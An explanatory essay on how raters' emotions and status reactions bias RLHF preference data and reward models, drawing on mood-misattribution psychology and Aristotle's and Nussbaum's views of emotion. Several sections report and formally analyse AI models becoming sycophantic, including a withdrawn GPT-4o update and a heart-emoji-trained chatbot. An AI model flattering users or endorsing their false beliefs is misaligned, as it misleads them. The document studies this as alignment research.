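# Emotional and status reactions in human ratings of AI answers, and how they are corrected

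## How a person's reaction becomes part of an AI system's training

Companies train an AI assistant in stages. In the first and largest, a language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) learns from a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. After this stage the model writes fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Later stages shape how it answers. In one of them, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favoured.

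A rater is a person who judges an AI system's answers. Some raters are paid and follow written guidelines, while others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Developers hope to learn from both which answers are better. But raters also enjoy agreement, resent correction, defer to a confident tone and get tired towards the end of a shift, and training on their ratings can pass the effects of any of this on to the model. People disagree about whether that is a defect in the ratings or part of what makes them useful.

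### Collecting the ratings

Suppose a user falls out with a friend and sends her a harsh message. He shows it to an AI system and asks whether it was fair. The system produces two answers. One warmly approves, telling him that his friend behaved badly and he was right to stand up for himself. The other corrects him, saying that the message was unfair, that one line served only to hurt, and that he might want to apologise.

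A rater reads both answers and picks one. This recorded choice is called a preference comparison, and it is the most common form of rating in this kind of training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that it is popular mainly because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer it, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, so a rater who slightly preferred the approving answer leaves the same record as one who loved it.

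Developers also collect scores for single answers, such as 1 to 5, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give in everyday use. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, notes that people find it hard to express the quality of a complex text as one number and that their scores vary a good deal. It also reports an old finding that people who train learning machines by hand give much more praise than blame.

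Professional workers supply the comparisons for the most popular models, usually through specialised vendors. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around half a million dollars and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. He also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should be the one who rates the answers, a question he traces to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the quarrel, the user has more reason than a stranger to like the approving answer. Companies increasingly replace some human raters with AI judges, language models that compare or score answers, though Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI ratings in the latest models.

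### From ratings to a reward

Training involves far more answers than people could ever read. Developers therefore use the ratings to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, called its reward. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets it out in the form that RLHF uses:

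P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards does not change the probability. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

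The formula can also be used to estimate the reward gap between two answers from raters' choices. If 73 of every 100 raters choose the approving answer over the correcting one, the best-fitting gap is about 1 in favour of approval. The gap is the same whether those 73 people found the answer wise or merely pleasant, because the data record their choices but not their reasons. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has read, so it has to generalise from features that the preferred answers share. If those answers tend to be warm or agree with the user, the model can start to reward warmth and agreement themselves.

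In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model only approximates human opinion, and a language model that chases its score hard enough will end up with answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. As Lambert puts it in *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, the step maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In symbols, training looks for the model with the highest value of

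average reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number τ sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the old model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ). When τ is small, the reward dominates, so a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the answers.

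Large developers combine several rewards, and the weight given to each shapes the resulting model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's rewards try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please.

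A developer can also train a model directly to elicit a feeling. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's answers. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, mostly when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often as a fond way to end a chat. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, then trained a language model on that reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

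In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving heart reactions a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7% over the baseline, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Most visibly, the model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight grew, and safety scores also fell. When trained hard to earn hearts, the model began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" So a reaction that takes a user a second to record can change how a large model behaves. It is unclear whether users were worse off, since people also give hearts to answers that helped them.

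### What a rater may feel

Affect is the general word for felt states, including emotions and moods. Unlike moods, emotions are about something in particular. The source of a feeling matters a great deal for ratings.

An integral emotion is one caused by the thing being judged, such as annoyance at a rude answer. In the quarrel, these emotions depend on who is rating. A user who rates the answers himself may feel relieved, vindicated and supported by the approving one, and perhaps slightly uneasy if he half knows that he went too far. The correcting answer may make him ashamed or angry, but also grateful if it puts into words a doubt he already had. A paid rater, who has no friendship at stake, may instead feel distaste at the flattery, indignation on the friend's behalf, admiration for the correcting answer's candour, or sympathy for the user that makes the same candour seem cold.

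A status reaction is a response to what an answer implies about the standing of the rater or of the answer's apparent author. The user may resent being judged by a machine, or may enjoy having a learned-sounding system on his side. A paid rater may favour the correcting answer because it reads as if a therapist wrote it. The rater may not feel anything in particular while doing this, because people often defer without noticing.

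An incidental emotion affects a rater's judgement even though the answers being rated didn't cause it. The rater may be tired, may have spent the past hour reading descriptions of abuse, or may have quarrelled with a friend that morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, build their argument on such cases. They call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment", meaning that it reflects the rater's condition at the time as well as the two texts. They hypothesise that raters under lasting strain come to prefer answers that validate the user at once and challenge late, if at all. When a user asks about a quarrel, that preference would favour the answer that approves of the user's side.

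The idea that strain from rating work affects people's ratings remains a hypothesis. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, and much less from people who compare AI answers. Outsiders can't easily test the hypothesis because the datasets open to analysis often include timestamps but usually don't record what a rater had read before, how long she had worked or whether she took breaks.

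### Bias, and the standard it departs from

An affective bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by a feeling that does not reflect the quality the rating should measure. Differences in raters' moods roughly cancel over many thousands of comparisons, but a feeling that pushes most raters the same way still shifts the average, however many ratings a company buys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift in preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward gap.

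The harder part of the definition is "the quality the rating should measure". To call a reaction a bias is to say that it pulls the rating away from what it should be, which requires an independent standard for the rating. Agreement among raters cannot provide that standard because, as *Bridging the Gap* points out, every rater may agree on a judgement and be mistaken. If the standard were simply that users like the answer, which is one item on OpenAI's list, then a user's pleasure at being told he was right would be what the rating should measure, not a bias.

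Four other standards have a better claim, and they do not always agree.

- **Accuracy.** This works well for a question about a date or a dose. In the quarrel it settles part of the matter: an answer can misreport what the message said or what the friend had done. Whether the message was *fair* is not a fact that anyone can look up, and some philosophers would deny that it is a fact of any kind.
- **The user's later verdict.** A month on, with the friendship mended or finished, which answer is he glad to have had? This standard respects his own view of his life, but hindsight has feelings of its own, and companies seldom go back to ask. What they can measure is whether people return. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is a correlation, and people come back to things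 they later regret.
- **Expert opinion.** A mediator or counsellor could judge the two answers with more experience than most raters have. But Han and colleagues began their project from the complaint that expert raters who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.
- **Considered judgement.** This is the judgement a person would reach in good conditions: informed, calm and without a personal stake. It is the most attractive of the four for a question like the user's and the hardest to observe. It also leaves open how much feeling a calm judge may have. Someone who felt nothing at all on reading a cruel line might be a worse judge of it.

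The same rating can be biased by one of these standards and sound by another. A paid rater who is indignant on the friend's behalf might give a rating that the user would disagree with next month but a counsellor would agree with today. Incidental emotions are the easy case, since hardly anyone thinks a rater's bad night should lower an answer's rating. Most of the dispute concerns integral emotions and status reactions, which at least respond to something in the answer.

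### Three views of what the reactions are worth

One view holds that emotional reactions are errors that distort a rating's measurement of quality, and that developers should remove the distortion through better design or statistics. A rival view holds that emotions are judgements of value. The paid rater's discomfort with the approving answer may be how she notices that the friend was wronged, and a procedure that removes the discomfort also discards what she noticed. A third view holds that a reaction should count only after the rater has asked what caused it and whether it fits the answer she is rating.

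Four questions divide these views, and evidence can bear on all of them.

1. Do people give high ratings to answers that please them but serve them badly? If they do so often, pleasure is a poor guide and the case for treating it as error gets stronger.
2. Do signs of authority, the experience of being corrected, or a label naming the author change how people rate an answer? Where the wording stays the same and the rating moves, the reaction is to something other than the wording.
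3. Can anyone separate feeling from quality in the rating data? The plan to remove emotional error depends on it, and if emotions are judgements of value there may be no clean line to find.
4. Do raters judge better when they examine their reactions? If examination leaves ratings no better, or only gives people more elaborate reasons for their first response, the view that relies on it is in trouble.

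## The view that emotional reactions are errors to be removed

On this view, a rating measures the answer, and the rater is the instrument. Any part of the rating that comes from her own state is error. It should be corrected even if the feeling behind it is sincere or admirable, just as a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy should be.

The view matters in practice only if feelings affect judgements unrelated to them, the effect remains after many thousands of ratings are averaged, and training on those ratings noticeably changes the model's behaviour. For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how unrelated feelings affect judgement. The arguments about averaging and training are newer and mostly mathematical.

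### Mistaking a mood for an opinion

Around 1980, a popular explanation for mood's effect on judgment was that cheerful people recall cheerful things, which makes whatever they are judging look better. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that mood affects judgment more directly. People often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to it. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) describes how they tested the two explanations against each other.

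In their first experiment, they asked 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room to describe a happy or a sad event from their lives in detail, and then to say how satisfied they were with life in general. They had told some of the students beforehand that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Describing a sad event lowered satisfaction with life, but not among students who could blame their mood on the room. The memory explanation doesn't easily account for this, because those students had the sad event just as fresh in their minds as the other students who described one, yet it had little effect once they discounted the feeling.

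In the famous second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned students at the University of Illinois and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. She called either on the first two sunny days of spring, after a long grey spell, or several days into a new stretch of rain. In some calls she didn't mention the weather. In others she asked in passing how the weather was there, or said that the study was about weather and mood. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports that the 84 participants were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather, because satisfaction rose on rainy days and stayed the same on sunny ones. Schwarz and Clore attributed this to people looking harder for the cause of a bad mood than of a good one.

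The best argument for treating emotional reactions as errors comes from the calls that mentioned the weather. Students who noticed the rain no longer let their gloom lower their ratings of how satisfied they were with their lives. Calling a rating biased requires a standard to compare it with, and here the students supplied that standard themselves, so nobody else had to decide how satisfied they should have been.

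The weather result itself has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the original effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by only about 1.5. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, matched an Australian household survey to weather records. Simonsohn reads their 90,000 observations as showing an effect of basically zero, but the paper itself reports robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects the satisfaction people report. Both readings could be right, since a sample that large can reliably detect an effect too small to matter. Simonsohn also cites an analysis of about a million Americans that found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

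Simonsohn argues that low scores on rainy days drove the difference in the 1983 study, not the first sun of spring. Those rainy days followed other rainy days, as most do, so he rejects the defence that the study found an effect because its sunny days were exceptional and lifted mood more than ordinary ones would. The study also divided 84 people by two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call. That left about fourteen people in each group, and groups that small can easily produce a large difference by chance.

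Simonsohn reports Schwarz's reply that the study was about misattributing a mood, and that the later studies never measured mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may be right even though the weather finding is probably wrong. That seems fair, but the idea that people mistake moods for opinions should then rest on evidence other than the weather finding, such as the experiment in the soundproofed room, which was also small. The more recent *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* tracked people's feelings and satisfaction over time. Its results fit the idea but are correlational, so they can't exclude other explanations.

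When moods affect judgements, they can push them in either direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room rated their lives as a whole lower but their own housing higher. In another experiment, people liked funny film clips better after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. A rater who has just read fifty descriptions of abuse might therefore find an ordinary answer either dreary or a relief. A developer who plans to subtract the effect of mood from ratings first has to find out the direction of that effect.

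Schwarz and Clore argue that people misread moods more easily than emotions, because they usually know what caused an emotion. They suggest that anger may distort unrelated judgements most after it has faded into a general irritation with no obvious source. An insulting answer may therefore distort a rater's scores for the answers that follow more than the score for the insulting answer itself.

### Anger and fear

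The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that anger and fear would affect judgement differently, even though both are unpleasant. They argued that each emotion carries its own outlook. Angry people tend to feel certain about what is happening and able to do something about it, while frightened people feel neither. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern held whether people were already fearful or angry or the experimenters had made them so.

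*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports the same effect outside the laboratory, in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, and anger reduced both. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. So what looks like a stable difference of opinion between two groups of raters may partly be a difference in how they feel at the time.

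Neither study involved AI answers, but the result might apply to them too. Suppose someone asks whether a headache needs a doctor, and one answer lists the warning signs while the other tells him not to worry. Two raters have spent the morning on distressing material, which has left one frightened and the other angry. The frightened rater leans towards the warnings and the angry one towards the reassurance. Both are judging the same headache, so if their emotions cause the disagreement, at least one of them is responding to something other than the danger.

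This strengthens the error view's claim that incidental emotions distort ratings, but it also makes the distortion harder to remove, because a correction that treats all distress alike would move the angry rater's judgements in the wrong direction.

### Why more ratings may not help

The natural reply is that moods cancel out over a hundred thousand comparisons.

That works if the shifts are independent of one another and centred on zero. Both conditions can fail, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the consequences. Raters under lasting strain may share a vendor, a schedule and a kind of material, so most of them could shift together towards validating answers.

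The arithmetic is short. Take a pair of answers that rested raters would split evenly, so that each wins half the time. Suppose that raters make 20% of the comparisons under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the more validating answer by 0.15. The average then becomes

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

That shift adds about 0.12, the logarithm of 0.53/0.47, to the fitted reward gap. If the training step reaches its ideal solution, the odds of the validating answer over the other one grow by a factor of e^(0.12/τ). Here τ is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write it as λ). If τ is 1, the odds rise by 13%, which few users would notice, but if τ is 0.1, they more than triple.

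Independence is a separate matter. If raters in the same workplace have good and bad weeks together, each additional rater adds less new information. Statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each workplace and ρ is the correlation between their judgements. With 200 raters per workplace and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much statistical information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / 20.9). At a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much as about 25.

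The expected shift stays at 0.03 whatever the correlation is, because the average of a set of numbers has the same expected value whether or not the numbers move together. Correlation does change how far a particular sample's average may stray from that value. With 1,000 independent ratings, chance typically moves an average near one half by about 1.6 percentage points, so a real shift of 3 points has a fair chance of being detected. With 48, chance typically moves it by about 7 points, and a shift of 3 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Shared working conditions would thus make the bias harder to detect.

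Moods shared within an office also weaken the argument that emotional reactions average out, even in the case that seems to favor it most, where those moods balance out over the years. If five offices of 200 raters produce a dataset in one month, it reflects only five office moods, which may not cancel out.

### A hypothesis with a plan for testing it

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation between raters in this kind of work, and that the true size of the effect is unknown. They offer a hypothesis and some ways it could fail, but do not claim direct evidence that raters' states changed while comparing answers or that such a change affected any particular model.

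The paper considers a rival explanation, that companies simply train their models to be warm. A model trained that way should be warmer about everything, including tax forms. If strained raters are responsible, the model should change mainly when users are in distress, validating them quickly and unconditionally and putting off any advice. The paper makes five predictions.

1. The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
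2. In the models' answers, the pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. On prompts from people in distress, affected models do much more validating for each attempt to steer the user towards help or coping.
5. On prompts that fall between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively and give fewer stock refusals.

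The first concerns the raters themselves, and only companies that hold records on individual raters can test it. The other four concern the models' behaviour, which anyone can examine.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, both with and without standing instructions from the developer. Software then measures how many unconditionally validating phrases the answers contain, how early the first one appears, how often hedging occurs, and the ratio of sentences that validate the user to sentences that redirect him. A trial run on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, would test whether the measurements are reliable enough to use.

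Even a clear positive result would not establish the cause, because the answers would look the same if a company had deliberately trained its model to be most comforting when users are most upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this, and say that only records on raters or controlled experiments could settle the question, for instance by comparing the choices of stressed and unstressed raters. Such an experiment would test the hypothesis better than any audit of models, but deliberately distressing people whose work is already distressing raises ethical problems.

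If the hypothesis is right, the usual quality checks would miss the problem. Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts ratings they kept out of its training. If the same strained raters also supplied those ratings, a reward model that has learned their bias passes the test because of that bias.

### When training makes agreement more common

Under the error view, the effects of strain and bad weather on ratings are easy to count as error. Counting the pleasure of being told one is right as error too requires cases where the pleasing answer is clearly worse, such as questions of fact. If a user believes something false, an answer that agrees with him is worse than one that corrects him, however it feels to read.

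Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user where accuracy or good judgement would not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when training on human preferences increases it. They begin by taking the reward model as given. Suppose a starting model agrees with a mistaken user some of the time and corrects him the rest of the time. After ideal training, the rate of agreement changes by exactly

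Cov(agreement, e^(reward/τ)) ÷ average of e^(reward/τ)

The covariance in the numerator is positive when its two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both taken over the answers that the starting model would give. So training makes agreement more common if and only if it tends to give extra weight to answers that agree. The theorem holds for any feature of an answer, such as length or warmth.

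Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistaken user 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.12 more than every correcting one, and τ is 0.1. Each agreeing answer then gets 3.3 times the weight of a correcting one, and the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 59%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises the rate to about 3%. This kind of training amplifies what the model already tends to do, so it adds little agreement to a model that very rarely gets the facts wrong, whatever the user thinks.

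When training pressure is weak (a large τ), whether agreement or correction becomes more common depends only on which has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Correcting answers average only 0.5, so weak pressure makes agreement more common. Strong pressure makes correction more common because it shifts the model toward the few correcting answers that score 5. The reverse can also happen, so a reward model that looks safe on average can produce a sycophantic model when the training pressure is strong.

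### What in the ratings produces the tilt

Optimisation can enlarge an existing preference for agreement. Reward tilt is the amount by which a reward model scores answers that agree with a mistaken user above answers that correct him. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. A choice between two agreeing answers gives no evidence of whether the rater prefers agreement or correction.

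The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these log-odds equal the reward gap between the two answers. They are 0 when raters split evenly and negative when raters usually prefer the other answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward tilt on a prompt equals this statistic.

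The tilt can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement. Log-odds fall without limit as a probability nears zero, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, giving each a log-odds of about +0.41. The tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, for a log-odds of about −4.6. Raters choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives correction the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

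Developers therefore can't tell which way training will push just by counting votes. Training may push toward correction even when raters usually prefer agreement, and a few overwhelming wins for agreement can outweigh a majority of votes for correction.

The exact result also assumes that raters' choices fit a single set of scores, which real choices may not. Raters might on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues show that in such cases a positive statistic still guarantees a positive tilt if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's average error. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model misses them by 0.02 on average, the statistic must exceed about 0.22. Below that there is no guarantee, and they construct an example with four answers in which the statistic is positive but the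 tilt is negative.

The bias they describe favours whatever the user has said, so it does not favour either side of a debate. Using equal numbers of prompts from each camp does not remove it, because raters can prefer answers that agree with the user in both camps. This is a second reason why large and varied samples may not average out a reaction. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, the shared cause is a workplace, but here it could simply be that raters don't want to see a person contradicted.

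### How often reward models score agreement higher

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this tilt. They took factual questions from public tests and added a mistaken user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer and says he isn't sure. In another, the model has already answered, and the user replies that he doesn't think that's right. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected him. They scored all 128 with openly available reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

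The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they made a tentative suggestion. It was similar across three reward models, the largest more than ten times the size of the smallest, so a bigger reward model did not help within that range.

They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour using best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers has a similar effect to training the model harder, but without retraining it. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile of reward is almost 14 times as likely to reach the user as it would be with N = 1, while an answer at the median is about 2,000 times less likely. As N grew, the model agreed with the user's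 mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a procedure that selects high scores will select whatever the reward model scores highly. But Shapira and colleagues had measured the tilt on answers that a different language model wrote under explicit instructions to agree or to correct. The test shows that the tilt carries over to answers that a model gives without such instructions. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found it more sycophantic afterwards. That fits the theory, although a single pair of models can't show that reward tilt was the cause.

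Although the reward models scored agreement higher on 30 to 40% of prompts, they scored correction higher on most prompts, so they had also learned something about accuracy. The instructions for the agreeing answers called for support and forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident or more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for that style. The reward models were also small and public, and those inside large companies may behave differently. Not all the prompts involve a user who is clearly mistaken; in one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

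The scores also can't show why raters chose as they did. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat when a person stops exercising, and thinks it does. A rater may prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or because correcting people feels rude, or she may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues mention both kinds of explanation, and conjecture that false beliefs matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts. Only the concern for kindness or politeness involves affective bias. A rater with the false belief needs correct information, and rest or emotional detachment won't improve her rating.

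### What removing the error would involve

The remedy depends on what a developer thinks causes the error. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right about strain, shorter exposure to distressing material, better pay and psychological support are part of quality control as well as decent treatment. If the cause is a general liking for agreement, better working conditions won't fix it, and developers might subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward or give less weight to doubtful ratings.

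Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for a more drastic step, relying less on human preferences and more on explicit rules or on other models. An AI judge has no moods, but it may have learned from people whose moods affected their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that one model's habits can pass to the next through the judgements it supplies. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated many of the comparisons used to train the Tülu 3 models in their planned trial. If GPT-4o was too inclined to validate people, the new model could pick up the habit without any human rater taking part.

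The mathematics of amplification applies to any trait, but calling agreement an error requires knowing that the user is wrong. A reader can look up the answer about muscle and fat in a textbook, but not who is right in the quarrel between the user and his friend.

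## The view that emotions are judgements of value

If the answer that approves of the harsh message makes a rater uncomfortable, a developer who holds the error view will want to remove the effect of that discomfort from her rating. Many philosophers would first ask what she is uncomfortable about. They hold that to feel indignation or shame is to judge something good or bad, and that the judgement may be correct.

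People who think emotions are judgements of value don't have to defend bad moods. In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Martha Nussbaum sets aside moods that have no object, such as general irritation, along with appetites such as hunger.

### Aristotle on anger

Aristotle wrote the *Rhetoric* in the fourth century BC for people who had to persuade an audience. To make listeners angry, a speaker needs to know what anger is about. Aristotle defines it as "an impulse, accompanied by pain, to a conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous slight", and adds that the slight must be unjustified and concern the angry person or his friends. Anger must also be directed at a particular person, such as a neighbour, rather than at mankind in general.

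For Aristotle, to slight someone is to treat them as obviously unimportant. One way is to say shaming things purely for pleasure, which he calls insolence. If the user wrote his cruellest line for that reason, his friend's anger on reading it would fit the definition. If he wrote it in retaliation for something she did, Aristotle would call it vengeance instead, and she would have to ask whether she deserved it. Either way, her anger includes a view of what happened and why, which someone who knew the facts could check.

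On this account, anger is a status reaction. Aristotle observes that people expect special respect from those they consider beneath them in birth, wealth, ability or skill at speaking, and that they resent a slight most when it comes from someone they consider unimportant. They are also most sensitive about qualities they fear they lack, whereas people who are sure they excel in a quality can ignore jeers about it. Both observations apply to the user, who may think that software has no right to judge him and may half suspect that he was cruel. But if the AI system holds no opinion of him, it hasn't slighted him, and his anger at it is mistaken.

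Aristotle also noticed that people who are ill, poor, thirsty or in love anger easily, because they are already in some distress. This fits with tired raters being harsher. He thought these people's anger was still directed at something, and that a sick man is quickest to resent disregard for his illness.

Aristotle then says that anger subsides when the angry person learns that the slight was unintentional or that the offender treats himself the same way, or when the offender admits the fault and is sorry. Unlike hunger, anger often stops because the person has learned something, which is a strong reason to think that anger rests on a belief.

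However, a person can get the belief from someone else. Aristotle advises speakers to present their opponents as guilty of the things that make people angry. The approving answer has a similar effect when it tells the user that his friend behaved badly.

### Nussbaum's theory

Nussbaum builds her theory around the death of her mother. She was lecturing in Dublin when she learned by phone that her mother, who was recovering from an operation in Philadelphia, had developed a massive infection. On the flight home she alternated between hope and fear, and felt angry at the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal. When she landed and called the hospital, a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

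She uses this story to argue against the idea that emotions are mindless forces that push a person around, as wind does. She grants that the idea captures how helpless she felt, but her emotions had features that wind lacks. Her fear was about her mother, and without that object it would have been mere trembling. She saw her mother in a particular way, as precious and in danger, and later, in grief, as precious and lost. She held beliefs about her mother's condition, and good news would have turned her fear to relief. She also regarded her mother as important to her own life.

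Nussbaum argues that to be angry, a person must believe that someone has damaged her or someone close to her, that the damage is serious, that whoever did it acted willingly, and that it would be right to punish him. If she gives up one of these beliefs, her anger should fade or change. Nussbaum's own anger at the flight attendants vanished when she reflected that they had meant no offence.

In Nussbaum's account, emotions involve judging things as important to one's own flourishing, or *eudaimonia* in Greek. This is why she grieves for her own mother but not for every good mother who dies. A person's conception of flourishing includes whatever she thinks her life would be incomplete without, such as people she loves for their own sake, and her emotions concern how those people and things are faring.

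This makes the theory awkward to apply to ratings. The friendship is not part of a paid rater's life, so one would expect her to feel little about it. She may still feel indignant on the friend's behalf if decent treatment between people is part of how she wants to live. Nussbaum allows for this, since she counts civic ties among the possible parts of a flourishing life, but her own examples are much more personal.

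Nussbaum goes further and identifies emotions with judgements, though someone could accept all of this and still say that judgements only cause emotions or form one part of them. She takes from the Stoics the idea that to judge is to assent to an appearance. For example, the sun looks about a foot wide. A child may accept that appearance, an astronomer rejects it, and someone who isn't sure can do neither. On the plane, Nussbaum could neither accept nor reject the appearance that she had lost her mother. Beside the hospital bed she accepted it, and in her view her grief was that acceptance.

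The claim is plausible only if the judgement includes the dead person's importance to the one judging. A hospital clerk can calmly accept that Betty Craven is dead, but Nussbaum denies that anyone can fully accept the death of a person they deeply love, who is central to their life, and remain undisturbed. On her view, if she had told the nurses that she was fine, she would have been in denial or accepting a judgement that left out that importance. This makes her theory hard to test, because she can say of any calm mourner that he hasn't fully accepted the death.

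### Emotions that are mistaken

If emotions are judgements, they can be true or false. Nussbaum writes that someone who grieves because he falsely ascribes great value to a thing is really grieving, but his grief is false. Whether an emotion is true is separate from whether the person has good grounds for it. Suppose the friend is angry because a forged screenshot convinced her that the user mocked her. Her anger is false, though she had good grounds for it. If she had merely guessed that he mocked her, and guessed correctly, her anger would be true but unjustified.

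In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, Nussbaum (2004) applies this view to the law and rejects calling emotions irrational as a class. She argues that a court should assess an emotion as it would a belief, by how reliable it is likely to be given its subject and the way people come to have it. Only a particular person's anger at a particular thing can be reasonable or unreasonable, not anger in general.

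Nussbaum thinks some emotions deserve more suspicion than others. An angry person claims that someone has wrongfully done serious harm. He may be badly wrong, as husbands were when they thought a wife's infidelity justified killing, but a court ought to consider that sort of claim. A disgusted person sees something as contaminating, and Nussbaum argues that societies have repeatedly seen Jews, women and gay men this way when they had harmed nobody. Once spelled out, the claim that they contaminate others provides no ground for a law. By the same argument, a developer should consider a rater's indignation at a cruel answer, but give much less weight to her disgust at an answer that treats a gay couple as ordinary.

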